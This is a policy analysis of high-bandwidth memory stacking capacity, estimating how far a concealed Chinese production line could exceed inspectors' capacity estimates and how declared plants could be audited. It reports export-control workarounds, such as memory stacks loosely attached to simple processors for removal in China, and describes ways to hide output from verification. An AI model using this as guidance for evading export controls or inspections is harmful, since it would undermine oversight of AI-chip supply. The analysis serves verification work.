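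AI Frontiers names foreign suppliers of CXMT's wafer-making equipment, including ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, but no supplier of its bonders. It notes that US controls did not cover hybrid bonding equipment and recommends restrictions on Chinese packaging companies that support Huawei. This implies that some of those companies could still buy equipment fairly freely. Because so few machines are involved, a handful of unrecorded sales could change an estimate of Chinese stacking capacity by a third or more.

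### Delays in making DRAM and delays in stacking it

A stacking line needs DRAM dies, and these often take longer to secure than bonders. SK hynix opened the first clean room at M15X in October 2025 and reportedly started wafers there in February 2026, the month it opened a second. The plant was due to begin operations in the second half of 2026 at 40,000 wafers a month and to reach about 80,000 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026). Initial volume would come 9–14 months after the first clean room opened, and the higher rate 15–26 months after. Hanmi's contract for the bonders ran for less than three months, so a company with its own DRAM plant can wait to order bonders until it knows when the dies will come.

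Suppose each wafer at M15X gives 400 good dies, and all of them go into HBM. At 40,000 wafers a month, the plant would supply 16 million dies. Fifteen bonders, each placing 750 dies an hour and spending 77% of the year on product, would place 6.3 million a month, so SK hynix would need about 38 bonders to place them all. Its other bonders may have spare capacity, and some of the plant's DRAM may go into ordinary memory. A year's HBM output therefore cannot be estimated from the wafer figure or the bonder order alone.

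At the same assumed 400 good dies a wafer, China's 7 million stacks would take about 14,000 wafers a month. CXMT's problem is more likely to be die yield. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they expose the same layer several times with older ones, which AI Frontiers associates with more defects and slower production. An analysis it cites suggests CXMT has enough equipment for HBM through 2026 or 2027 but will then struggle to expand or move to newer generations.

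The two kinds of delay look different inside a plant. If good dies are scarce, the bonders stand idle. If the stacking process is poor, the bonders are busy but many finished stacks fail. Running longer hours produces more good stacks only in the second case, and it wastes many dies.

Taller stacks are more likely to be lost to a failed placement. If 95% of placements succeed, 66% of eight-die stacks survive, but only 54% of twelve-die stacks do. An inexperienced operator would do well to start with eight-die stacks, even though each holds less memory.

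An operator could also avoid the DRAM delay by stockpiling dies or wafers, and would then only need to set up the stacking line. Stockpiling finished stacks avoids both delays, as Chinese buyers did with their purchases from Samsung. AI Frontiers describes another way around both delays, in which several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove them. Counting bonders in China would miss the memory obtained in either of these ways.

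### Losing the vendor's engineers

The company that built a new bonder does much of the work of starting it. Hanwha opened a technology centre near SK hynix's plant in Icheon. According to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*, staff there install and inspect machines, work on running the process, respond to unexpected problems and handle the customer's requests for changes. A company representative said frequent checks were important because the machines were newly deployed.

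A concealed line would have to do without most of this help even if no export control applied to it, because a visiting engineer would see the line. The owner would have to train technicians or hire people who had done the work elsewhere.

The effects of losing vendor support are better known for wafer-making than for stacking. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a US congressional subcommittee that American rules had made US toolmakers stop all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese plants. Companies from allied countries largely continued theirs. He said their machines and maintenance helped the most advanced plants, including one run by the processor maker SMIC, to keep operating, expand and improve their yields. Fujian Jinhua, a young DRAM maker that lost access to American equipment in 2018, nearly went out of business. SMIC and Fujian Jinhua differed in many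 ways, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that losing suppliers does the most harm before a plant has learned to run its machines.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), which argued for tighter controls, predicted that if the United States used its strictest option, existing Chinese plants would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Allied companies have continued to service the machines, so the prediction remains untested. Six months is also about how often immersion lithography machines need specialist maintenance, which ASML often provides on site, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute.

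That evidence applies directly to making DRAM and only loosely to stacking it. A bonder has no equivalent of a lithography machine's optics, and its owner can stockpile or perhaps copy its nozzles and heaters. CXMT may also still have some foreign help. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that a change in how US rules measured DRAM features had put CXMT's process back outside the restrictions, and according to AI Frontiers, in late 2024 the company avoided the trade blacklist that covers many other Chinese firms.

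By a rough calculation, a line of 15 bonders might lose about 15% of its output without vendor support. The calculation assumes that each bonder is normally up for 85 of every 100 scheduled hours, with 5 hours of planned maintenance and 10 of breakdowns. If each repair takes twice as long without the vendor, the same 85 hours of work come with 25 hours of downtime instead of 15, and uptime falls to 77%. If the owner also has to strip one bonder for parts, the other 14 do as much work as 15 machines with 72% uptime.

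The loss in uptime would be serious for a commercial plant, but two extra months before the first usable stack would reduce first-year output more, since each month of delay removes about 8% of a year's output. Vendor engineers know from other installations what a poor joint looks like and which setting to change. Without them, the line's own staff have to learn this by trial and error, which spoils dies.

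Patel and colleagues describe Chinese plants that run the same experiments on a domestic machine and a foreign one side by side, so that engineers can use the foreign machine's data to calibrate the domestic one. A packager that already owned a few well-tuned foreign bonders might be able to train its staff and adjust new machines this way, though it would still need those first bonders to work.

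### How long the ramp takes

The ranges below run from bonder delivery and assume that the clean room is ready and DRAM dies are available. They are judgements, because no company publishes a full timeline for an HBM line. As in the first section's model, *T* is the time with no usable output and *R* is the time output then takes to rise to the full rate.

| Operator | *T*, months | *R*, months | Whole ramp, months | First-year output | Output over two years |
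|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, adding bonders for a proven stack | 1–3 | 2–3 | 3–6 | 63–83% | 81–92% |
| Experienced, starting a new HBM generation | 4–9 | 4–6 | 8–15 | 6–50% | 50–75% |
| Inexperienced, without vendor support | 9–18 | 9–12 | 18–30 | 0–4% | 6–44% |

The percentages compare output with what the same bonders would make if they ran at their full rate from the day they arrived.

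For a proven stack, the SK hynix contracts allow 11–12 weeks for building, delivering and perhaps installing the bonders, so one to three months from arrival to first output is reasonable. For a new generation, the range is four to nine months. Four months applies to an operator that sets its own standards and passes its own tests at the first attempt, and nine months is the longest that Nvidia's approval of SK hynix's HBM4 can have taken. Samsung's HBM3E took 19 months, longer than this range, because it kept failing one customer's tests.

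The figures for an inexperienced operator aren't based on a good precedent. ASE had vendor help and long experience of related work, and still needed six to nine months after installation for its first full-process lines. Nine months without usable output is therefore optimistic for a newcomer working alone, while 18 months allows for one failed attempt and a redesign. CXMT's three-to-four-year lag behind its competitors can't narrow the range because it measures the gap between their products, not how long a line takes to start. An operator that tried to copy the latest twelve-die stacks could easily need more than 30 months.

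A line's experience lies in its staff and process, so even a new building can house an experienced line. A company with a declared HBM line could tune its process and train its crews there, then install the same model of bonder in a concealed plant and reach full output in three to six months. An inspector who assumed that a newly discovered line belonged in the bottom row could underestimate its first-year output by a factor of fifteen or more.

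## Plants that ran beyond their usual hours

After ramp-up, a line's owner can raise output by running the machines longer, getting more from each hour or buying more machines. Published totals rarely separate these causes. Factories under unusual pressure give some idea of how much extra running time alone can raise output, but none of the evidence comes from an HBM line and much of it is self-reported by companies.

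### Wire bonders in the chip shortage

In the first quarter of 2021, during the 2020–2022 chip shortage, most of ASE's packaging and testing lines were running at or near full capacity and its wire-bonding lines could not keep up with demand, according to AllMind's *ASX Q1 2021 Earnings Call* (2021). Ho and Ke reported in *Wire-bonding capacity to stay short of demand throughout 2021* that Tien Wu expected the wire-bonding shortage to last all year. About 90% of ASE's wire-bonding customers had signed two-year supply contracts, according to the Taipei Times (2021), so the company could expect to keep its machines busy.

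From then on, growth depended mainly on new machines. ASE had slightly more than 26,000 wire bonders at the end of 2020. In February 2021 it planned to add 1,800 that year, or about 7%. By its first-quarter call, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Trailing Edge is Going Gangbusters ($KLIC)*, it had raised this to 10–15%, or roughly 2,600–3,900. But bonders took 40 to 52 weeks to arrive, so one ordered that spring would not come until 2022. Lead times for both wire bonders and testers later passed 52 weeks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kulicke & Soffa Industries, $KLIC, Crushes Earnings But Continues To Sandbag*. If the machines due in 2021 arrived evenly through the year and started work at once, ASE had on average only 5–7.5% more bonders during the year than at its start.

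Even that may not have meant 5–7.5% more packages. ASE said its wire-bonding lines were short of capacity partly because each package had become more complex to bond. If the average package needs 10% more bonding time, a plant with 10% more bonders makes the same number of packages as before. An inspector who saw more bonders and flat output might wrongly conclude that machines were idle. The effect is larger for HBM, since a twelve-die stack takes 50% more placements than an eight-die one.

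A market report on the forum TechPowerUp attributed some of the lost capacity at ASE and Amkor in 2021 to shortages of chips, lead frames and substrates. Power rationing in China also affected ASE's plant in Suzhou. Some machines were probably idle for lack of parts even while customers were waiting for capacity.

The best industry figures for normal and peak utilization cover wafer fabs, which make the chips before packaging. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the US chip industry's trade group, describes anything above 80% as "full" in the long run. Yinug, the association's director of industry statistics, wrote during the shortage that fabs typically run above 80% in an upturn and that some reach 90–100%. Most fabs in a U.S. Department of Commerce survey were already running at 90% or more, and the department concluded that they could add little output without new buildings.

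| Change in utilization | Extra output from the same tools |
|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 12.5% |
| 80% to 95% | 19% |
| 80% to 100% | 25% |
| 90% to 100% | 11% |

The department also found that demand in 2021 was as much as 17% above its 2019 level. A fab running at 80% utilization could have met that increase by going to 94%, but one already at 90% could not have. Yinug measures utilization against available capacity, so a packager that closed every weekend could report 100% and still have two unused days a week. For a plant that never closes, a fair estimate is that it can get 10–25% more output from its existing tools during a boom.

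### Malaysian packaging plants with part of their staff

Malaysia's role in the chip industry is mainly packaging, which needs a lot of labour, as the South China Morning Post notes in *Semiconductor shortage*. When the country tightened its Covid restrictions in June 2021, the trade outlet Evertiq expected little disruption because the rules exempted chip plants from closing (*Lockdown in Malaysia to have no effect on chip companies*).

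Exempt plants still faced staffing limits and infections. Electronics companies were working with 60% of their workforce that month, according to the Malaysian Investment Development Authority's *Global chip demand remains high* (2021). DIGITIMES reported that some chip plants had to shut temporarily and could then reopen with as little as 30% of their employees. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that unofficial guidelines required a factory with more than three infected workers to close for up to two weeks.

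STMicroelectronics stopped its assembly plant in Muar for 11 days, Fortune (2021) reported. That is about 12% of a quarter's production time, or 3% of a year's. Infineon estimated that one of its Malaysian sites had lost two to three weeks of production in total to disinfection, quarantine and testing, according to SemiMedia, or 15–23% of a quarter and 4–6% of a year. A closure of this length can ruin a delivery schedule while changing an annual output estimate only slightly.

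None of these reports gives the output of a plant running with 60% of its staff, but the hours required can be estimated from the four-crew pattern in the first section, in which each worker averages 42 hours a week. With 60% of the workers, a plant could staff every machine around the clock if each person worked 70 hours a week. With 30%, each would have to work 140 of the week's 168 hours, so the plant would have to stop some machines or have each operator look after more of them. This holds only if the limit applied to the whole payroll. If it applied to the number of people on site at any moment, longer shifts would not have helped.

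Malaysian chip companies later planned to expand to meet rising demand. In an industry survey, they expected to create about 4,600 jobs over the next two years, spend about four billion ringgit (US$960 million) and add 3.4 million square feet of floor space. Output growth after such an expansion would be weak evidence of how hard the original machines could run.

### Chip workers who lived in the plant

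During Shanghai's lockdown in spring 2022, many factories stayed open as "closed loops", in which staff worked, ate and slept on site or nearby. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, housed more than 6,000 workers in five factories from 27 March and turned corridors into sleeping quarters, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). SMIC kept over 60% of the staff at its Zhangjiang site in a closed loop from mid-March and told the South China Morning Post that production was normal.

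The table also includes figures from *Shanghai’s Chipmakers Reach 90% Capacity Amid Lockdown* (Jin, 2022) and from the local government of the Lin-gang Special Area (2022), where the chipmaker GTA has a plant. For comparison, it lists a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce in China that Fortune (2022) reported.

| Who | Staff on site | When | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, Zhangjiang | Over 60% | From mid-March | "Normal" |
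| GTA, Lin-gang | Almost 1,000 people | 15 March to at least mid-May | Full capacity |
| Most Shanghai chipmakers | Not stated | Late April | About 80% of normal |
| Shanghai chipmakers | Not stated | Mid-May | About 90% of normal |
| German firms allowed to open in Shanghai or Beijing | Not stated | 6–8 May | 46% of capacity |

GTA's workers had been living on site in a closed loop for about nine weeks when the plant's acting general manager told Jin that it was running at full capacity. This is the best evidence that a fab can keep running for two months with a live-in workforce, but it is the manager's own account, given when city and national officials badly wanted factories to look busy.

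SMIC later changed its account. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the lockdown had affected production despite the closed loop and could reduce it by 5% that quarter, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC warns of lower production from Shanghai lockdown*. SMIC also has plants in other cities, so if the 5% referred to the whole company and Shanghai normally made half its output, the Shanghai plants would have lost 10% of their output.

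SMIC's loop wasn't completely closed either, since workers who lived near the factory could keep commuting if they tested negative, according to the trade magazine Assembly. Some of the staff outside the loop were probably office workers who could work from home. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the operators did the work of all of them.

The chipmakers that kept running were also a favoured group. Yicai Global reported that only 60 of Shanghai's roughly 800 chip companies were allowed to resume work, and that large ones like SMIC had government support while some small factories were struggling. Plants whose workers slept on site still needed regular deliveries, and the German firms blamed their low output on poor logistics and shortages of raw materials as well as on workers confined to their homes.

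None of these plants reported making more than usual. The closed loops show that a plant can replace commuting workers with resident ones and lose perhaps 0–20% of its output. They don't show that doing so can increase output. A packaging line might lose more, since it usually needs more operators than a fab of similar value. TechNode (2022) lists ASE, which packages chips, among the companies in Zhangjiang, but the output claims come from chipmakers.

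Workers may not accept live-in conditions for long. On 5 May, hundreds of employees at a Shanghai plant of Quanta, a Taiwanese electronics assembler, jumped the gates and clashed with guards, reportedly because they wanted to go out for necessities. Economists told Fortune (2022) that other factories were probably having similar trouble. Shanghai's closed loops were about six weeks old by then, and Quanta's plant had only just partly reopened. An owner who wanted to keep a live-in line running for a year would probably have to rotate crews, which means training more people and letting more people know about the plant.

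### German factories on a single shift

Germany in the Second World War is the best-known case of a country whose arms industry appeared to have whole shifts unused. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an American inquiry into the effects of Allied bombing, inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas and questioned the surviving leaders. It concluded that "a great deal of German industry" had worked a single shift throughout the war. The average working week was shorter than Britain's, and fewer German women worked in industry than in the First World War. Machinery was plentiful and only partly used, so factories could replace bombed machines with idle ones.

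The phrase "a great deal" is too vague to turn into a scheduled share. Gilbert was more specific about aircraft in a 1946 article on the air offensive. He wrote that many important industries had so much capacity that they could run on one shift, or otherwise below full capacity, until the last year of the war, and that aircraft plants were the most conspicuous example.

In late February 1944, Allied bombers attacked Germany's fighter factories for five days. The leaders of the German aircraft programme estimated that the raids had knocked out enough capacity to halve planned output for about two and a half months. But production of single-engine fighters rose by 30% in March and had trebled by September. Gilbert credits rapid repairs, multiple shifts and extra rations for people who worked long hours. If half the capacity had been out of action throughout March, the other half would have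 produced 2.6 times as much as before, but the true figure is lower because some of the damage was repaired.

Going from one shift to three would also triple the hours, but the match is partly a coincidence. February was a poor month to measure from, because the raids fell at the end of it. A new emergency body, the Fighter Staff, gave the factories priority for resources and terrorized their managers. The industry also moved capacity from other aircraft to fighters. In 1943 or 1944, for example, the government ordered the aircraft maker Heinkel to stop building a bomber at its Oranienburg plant and assemble fighters instead.

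By Gilbert's figures, average tank output in 1944 was five times that of early 1942, while output of ammunition and other weapons tripled. A plant that goes from one shift on weekdays to continuous operation multiplies its hours by 4.2, so longer hours alone could not explain the whole increase in tanks.

### What Allied analysts had assumed

Allied planners expected damage to factories to reduce output, but damage does this quickly only when factories have little slack. The planners' surprise after the war suggests they had not allowed for much slack. Gilbert called the underuse of German industry one of the war's "astounding revelations" and wrote that Allied intelligence had grossly underestimated fighter production in the months before the Normandy landings. He wondered whether the invasion would have gone ahead on schedule if the Allies had known the real figures.

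Earlier in the war, the Allies had made the opposite mistake and overestimated German tank production. Conventional intelligence put it at about 1,400 a month from June 1940 to September 1942, according to Statistical Consultants Ltd, a New Zealand firm. The true figure was 245. The analysts had counted tanks on the battlefield and had factories secretly watched. They may have assumed that the factories were working at full capacity, but the battlefield counts could just as easily have been wrong.

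A separate estimate based on the tanks' serial numbers was 246 a month. This method needs no assumptions about shifts, uptime or ramp-up, because it starts from finished products. It was far more accurate than watching factories, but it requires a sample of products that the maker numbered in sequence.

### How much came from longer hours

Historians disagree about what caused the rise in German arms production. The traditional account credits Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942 and oversaw a tripling of output. The Bombing Survey attributed the increase more to greater efficiency than to general mobilization, and took it as a sign that Germany had previously left considerable capacity unused. According to figures published after the war, the number of arms workers in Germany grew by only 30% over the same period, so output per worker would have risen 2.3-fold.

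Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, question both the size and the timing of the increase in German arms output. The official index started from two unusually weak months, and it included weapons made in occupied countries and aircraft that had only been repaired. Their own figures come from the annual audits of seven firms that together made up about half of the aircraft industry. Before 1941, the firms' plant and equipment grew by an average of 18.3% a year and their manual workforce by 24.5%. Output per worker rose by 17.3% in both 1938 and 1939 but by only 3.5% in 1942, Speer's first year.

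Much of the early gain came from practice. Three of the firms cut their average time to build a Ju 88 bomber from 100,000 working hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) also describes the growth in aircraft output as continuous. For the arms industry as a whole, *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) finds no break in 1942 and calls the armament miracle a statistical construct.

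These historians accept that machines stood idle at night. Budraß and colleagues attribute this to the army taking so many men that firms often could not staff a second or third shift. Junkers, the largest of the seven, lengthened its average working week from 53 hours in 1938/39 to 58 in 1940/41, an increase of only 9%.

*Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) includes a count of the machines, which can be used to check this for metalworking as a whole. The table shows the results alongside the other measures.

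| Measure | Period | Ratio to earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Arms output, official index | Early 1942 to July 1944 | Over 3 |
| Single-engine fighters | February to September 1944 | About 3 |
| Metalworking output | 1939 to 1944 | 2.03 |
| Machine tools in metalworking | 1938 to 1944 | 1.57 |
| Workers in metalworking | 1939 to 1944 | 1.35 |
| Output per machine tool | 1939 to 1944 | 1.28 |
| Weekly hours at Junkers | 1938/39 to 1940/41 | 1.09 |

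Ristuccia and Tooze split the growth in output with a standard formula:

*output growth = 0.3 × growth in machines + 0.7 × growth in workers + remainder*

Metalworking output grew by 103%. Extra machines contributed 0.3 × 57%, or 17 percentage points, and extra workers 0.7 × 35%, or about 25. The remaining 61 points, about 60% of the growth, include the effects of longer shifts, because the formula counts machines and workers but not the hours they worked. They also include the effects of practice, simpler designs and larger batches.

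Longer shifts probably played a small part. The number of machines grew faster than the number of workers, so by 1944 there were about 14% fewer workers per machine. Even if everyone's working week had lengthened as much as at Junkers, the hours worked per machine would have fallen by about 6%. The average machine tool could have run for longer only if each worker looked after more machines. Fighter production in 1944 could have been an exception, because the government could transfer workers to it from elsewhere.

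The Bombing Survey believed that German firms had hoarded machine tools as protection against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze accept that firms may have hoarded some tools, but they show that most of the huge stock was recent and that much of it suited mass production. Both accounts allow for idle machines, but they differ on whether the machines were a reserve that firms had neglected or new capacity that Germany could not staff.

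In the summer of 1942, Heinkel decided to run more than one shift at Oranienburg and took the additional workers from a nearby concentration camp. By March 1944, prisoners made up 53% of its manual workforce. Output per worker fell, but Heinkel was switching to a new bomber at the same time, so the audits cannot show how much of the fall was due to the extra shift.

Longer days can also add less output than the extra hours suggest. The Timaru Herald's *German Industrial Efficiency* (October 1944), drawing on the Economist, described a factory that had hoped to raise output by up to 25% through longer hours but gained only 5%. This is second-hand wartime reporting on one unnamed factory. A thermocompression bonder's hourly output would fall less, because the machine works at the same speed however tired its operator is, though tired technicians take longer to clear a jam and are more likely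 to miss a worn nozzle.

American metalworking firms raised their output per machine tool by 131% between 1939 and 1944, according to Ristuccia and Tooze's calculation, and the output and machine counts in the same paper imply an even larger increase. Ristuccia and Tooze point out that the war barely disrupted American factories and that firms there concentrated their spending on the tools whose shortage was limiting production. The total number of machine tools grew by about 60%, but the number of precision boring machines rose more than sixfold and the number of thread grinders almost eightfold. A small purchase of the right machines can therefore let all the others run harder while barely changing the total count.

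## How far a concealed line could exceed a capacity estimate

Wartime factories changed their workers, machines, products and hours all at once, so their output can't show what longer hours alone achieved. A calculation can hold the machines fixed and change only how they run. The overrun factor is a line's actual good output divided by the output that a capacity-based estimate gives for it. If the analyst has the right number of bonders, speed and yield, those terms cancel:

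*overrun factor = actual running fraction ÷ assumed running fraction*

A factor of 1.24 means that the line makes 24% more than the analyst estimated. A factor below 1 means that it makes less.

### Ten bonders and four baselines

Suppose the ten bonders in the first section, which each place 750 dies an hour, belong to a concealed line that never closes. Suppose also that they can work for 92% of the year and spend 97% of that time on product. The running fraction is then 1.00 × 0.92 × 0.97, or 0.89, and the line places 58.6 million dies a year.

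The table compares this line with four assumptions an analyst might make, all with 90% uptime.

| What the analyst assumes | Assumed running fraction | Overrun factor, line at 0.89 | Overrun factor, line at 0.77–0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation, 95% loading | 0.86 | 1.04 | 0.90–1.01 |
| Continuous operation, 80% loading | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.07–1.19 |
| Continuous operation, 60% loading | 0.54 | 1.65 | 1.43–1.59 |
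| Two shifts on five days, 95% loading | 0.41 | 2.2 | 1.9–2.1 |

The inputs for the hard-run line are illustrative and slightly high, with uptime and loading each two percentage points above the best values that the factory studies support for a single-product line. The last column therefore replaces 0.89 with the upper half of the range for such a line. With that correction, a concealed line could barely exceed an estimate that assumes a full line running around the clock, and the estimate may be about a tenth too high.

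Some of these baselines are more plausible than others. Continuous operation with 80% loading is close to the upper end of what ASE's reported utilization implied for early 2026. An analyst might choose 60% after reading the unattributed claim about TSMC's CoWoS lines in August 2025. None of the recent evidence suggests that a busy advanced packager closes at night and on weekends, so the two-shift baseline would be a poor choice for an HBM line, though it could be right for a quiet plant. A baseline of one weekday shift would raise the factor to 4.4.

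Higher uptime from better maintenance contributes little to any of these gains. Against the baseline with 80% loading, keeping the bonders supplied with work adds 21%, and higher uptime adds only 2%. Against the two-shift baseline, the extra hours multiply output by 2.1, while uptime and loading together add about 4%. An error in the assumed uptime also tends to cancel, because the analyst's estimate and the operator's line involve the same kind of machine. If thermocompression bonders achieve only 85% uptime, correcting both sides of the comparison leaves the factor almost unchanged.

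If 99.5% of placements succeed and each memory stack has twelve dies, the analyst expects 3.7 million good stacks a year, but the line makes 4.6 million, or 24% more. The extra stacks would be enough for about 111,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, before any losses in packaging.

### Losses that reduce the gain

That result assumes that running the line harder does not affect yield. If placement success fell from 99.5% to 99.0%, the share of good twelve-die stacks would fall from 94.2% to 88.6%, and the overrun factor would drop from 1.24 to 1.17. For eight-die stacks, it would drop only to 1.19.

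A drop in placement success matters more for a line that had little idle time to begin with. For a line already running at 95% loading, a fall to 99.1% would cancel the whole gain. For a line going from two weekday shifts to continuous operation, placement success would have to fall to about 93% to cancel the gain from the extra hours.

The half-point fall is an assumption, and longer hours may not cause it. If the bonders run more because dies arrive on time, their placements should be as good as before. The risk comes mainly from postponed cleaning and tired technicians.

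A shortage of parts reduces output more directly. If one bonder in ten stands idle for lack of a bond head or heater, output and the factor both fall by 10%, which brings the factor to 1.12. Losing the vendor's engineers would reduce output more, and at the 72% effective uptime estimated earlier for that case, the line would make slightly less than the analyst expected.

The operator also needs enough people. The line has to run for more than 136 hours a week to exceed the estimate. Three crews working 42 hours a week cover only 126 of the 168 hours, which lowers the factor to 0.93. The crews could cover all 168 hours by working 56-hour weeks, but the wartime and lockdown cases give little reason to expect them to do so for years without problems. Training more technicians takes time even for commercial companies. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify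 skilled labour as a bottleneck on the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade. They study the whole industry, but a small secret line has to recruit from the same specialists.

Running the bonders harder takes more dies. At 400 good dies per wafer, the analyst's estimate implies about 9,900 DRAM wafers a month, and the hard-run line needs 2,400 more. A DRAM plant that is already full cannot supply them. Lower placement success makes the shortage worse, because each good stack uses 13.5 dies on average instead of 12.7.

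A slower step elsewhere on the line limits output just as a shortage of dies does. If the testers can handle only 10% more stacks than the analyst expects the line to make, the overrun factor cannot exceed 1.10 however long the bonders run.

| Change to the hard-run line | Overrun factor |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.24 |
| Placement success falls from 99.5% to 99.0% | 1.17 |
| One bonder in ten waits for parts | 1.12 |
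| Die supply is only 10% above what the estimate implies | 1.10 |
| Repairs without the vendor's engineers | 0.97 |
| Three crews instead of four | 0.93 |

These reductions combine in different ways. The effects of lower yield and idle bonders multiply, so the two together give 1.05. A limit on dies instead caps output. If the line has only 10% more dies than the estimate implies, an idle bonder does not reduce output further, because the other nine can still place every die. Lower yield would still reduce output, because the line cannot replace the wasted dies.

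An overrun in memory stacks may not produce more accelerators either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, advanced packaging was the major bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. Extra stacks made then would have waited for CoWoS packaging capacity. To estimate how many accelerators a concealed programme could build, an analyst has to find its slowest stage and apply the overrun factor there.

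### Speed, rejected parts and stock

Output could also exceed the estimate if each bonder places more dies an hour than the analyst assumes. Patel's range for an advanced bonder in 2022 was 500 to 1,000 dies an hour. If the analyst uses 750 and the true figure is 1,000, output is 33% above the estimate, which is more than the whole gain from running a well-used line harder. With a running-fraction factor of 1.24 as well, output is 1.65 times the estimate. If the true figure is 500, output falls 17% short of the estimate even with that factor.

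Most of this uncertainty is about which machine and process the line uses. An operator would gain less by speeding up a given process. In the process that Kulicke & Soffa described, heating and cooling took 71% of the bonding cycle. Shortening both by a tenth would let the bonder place about 8% more dies an hour and raise the factor from 1.24 to 1.33. The gain would disappear if the faster cycle reduced placement success from 99.5% to 98.9%. A different underfill or a newer bond head could increase output more, but the operator would have to qualify the process again.

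Accepting stacks that a commercial buyer would refuse adds the least output when yield is already high. At 99.5% placement success, only 5.8% of stacks fail, so even if every failed stack were usable, output would rise by just 6%. At 99.0%, more stacks fail, and if half of them still worked at a lower speed or capacity, the usable share would return to 94% and the factor to 1.24. The analyst has to decide whether to count such a stack as one unit, since it may give the accelerator less memory or bandwidth.

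If the process ran 8% faster and every stack were accepted, output would be about 1.4 times that of the 80% baseline. This is a favourable case because it assumes that the faster process causes no additional faults and that every failed stack has some use.

How long a line runs can matter more than any of these improvements. A line that exceeds its estimate by 24% for five years produces an excess of 1.2 years of estimated output, or 4.4 million stacks in the example. If it exceeds the estimate by 4%, the excess after five years is about 11 weeks of estimated output. The annual overrun factor does not grow over time, so an analyst who reports only that figure will not convey how much unexpected stock may exist.

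A stock of dies can also relieve an upstream shortage. If the operator began with enough extra dies for a year at the analyst's assumed rate, they could cover the hard-run line's additional needs for about four years. After that, the DRAM plant's output would limit the line again.

Stock also makes it harder to check an estimate against finished products. Epoch AI calculates the main chip designers' component use from chip sales, adjusted for inventory. It infers Nvidia's and AMD's inventories from their balance sheets and assumes that CoWoS and HBM are used eight weeks before the sale. A concealed operator publishes neither sales nor a balance sheet, so an analyst who later found its accelerators would not know how long their memory had been in storage.

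### A new line's first years

The calculations so far describe a line at full output. For a new line, the speed of the ramp-up can matter more than the running fraction. In the first section's example, three months of installation and a six-month rise gave 50% of a full year's output in the first year. If the rise takes only three months, the line delivers 62.5%, a quarter more. The faster rise doesn't increase output in later years, so the gain in total output shrinks to 8% over two years and 3% over five.

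In the next table, the analyst assumes the six-month rise and a running fraction of 0.72. Each line follows the ramp ranges for HBM and eventually reaches a running fraction of 0.89.

| Operator of the new line | First year | First two years | Each year at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, with a proven stack | 1.6–2.1 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.24 |
| Experienced, with a new HBM generation | 0.15–1.24 | 0.8–1.24 | 1.24 |
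| Inexperienced, without vendor support | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.7 | 1.24 |

In the first year, an experienced operator could produce twice the analyst's estimate, while a newcomer might produce almost nothing. The 1.24 in the bottom row is the least certain entry, because a team that takes two years to make a working stack is unlikely to run its bonders better than the best factories in the studies. The effective uptime of 72% in the previous table is more realistic for a newcomer and would lower the long-run factor to about 0.97.

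The result also depends on when the analyst assumes full production begins. An estimate that treats every delivered bonder as fully productive from the first day overstates first-year output, and running the line harder offsets only part of that error. With the six-month ramp-up, the hard-run line would make only 62% of the estimated output.

### A typical or a maximum running fraction

An analyst could avoid most overruns by assuming that every line runs at maximum output, but this would greatly overstate what ordinary producers make. The table shows the estimate divided by actual output for four kinds of line, using midpoints from the earlier ranges where a line has no single figure.

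| Actual line | Running fraction | Estimate ÷ actual output, assuming 0.72 | Estimate ÷ actual output, assuming 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-run concealed line | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Single-product line | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Contract packager with mixed products | 0.62 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Amkor at its low point | 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The maximum is the right choice for estimating how much a line could have made, for example when a government wants to know the worst case, but a bad one for estimating what a country's packagers did make. An inspector who compared declared output with the maximum would find 19% apparently missing from a plant that ran at 0.72 and 31% from the mixed packager, though most of those gaps would be idle time.

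Using the typical figure alone gives a reasonable total for ordinary plants but understates the output of a line whose owner has a reason to run it harder. Reporting both figures as a range is more honest, as long as the analyst makes clear that the upper figure is a limit rather than a forecast.

At a declared plant, inspectors can improve on a capacity estimate by asking for an account of idle hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting" for data centres, in which an operator shows that its chips have too few unexplained hours left for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a related problem as unsolved. To check whether declared work adds up to the expected total, a verifier must estimate the best utilization a cluster could achieve and the power it would draw. Packaging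 lines raise the same problem, with bonder-hours in place of chip-hours.

Applied to ten declared bonders, the accounts might look like this:

| Use of the bonders' time | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| All ten bonders, calendar time | 87,600 |
| Placing the 47.3 million dies that the plant declared | 63,100 |
| Documented maintenance and repairs | 8,800 |
| Remaining idle time | 15,800 |

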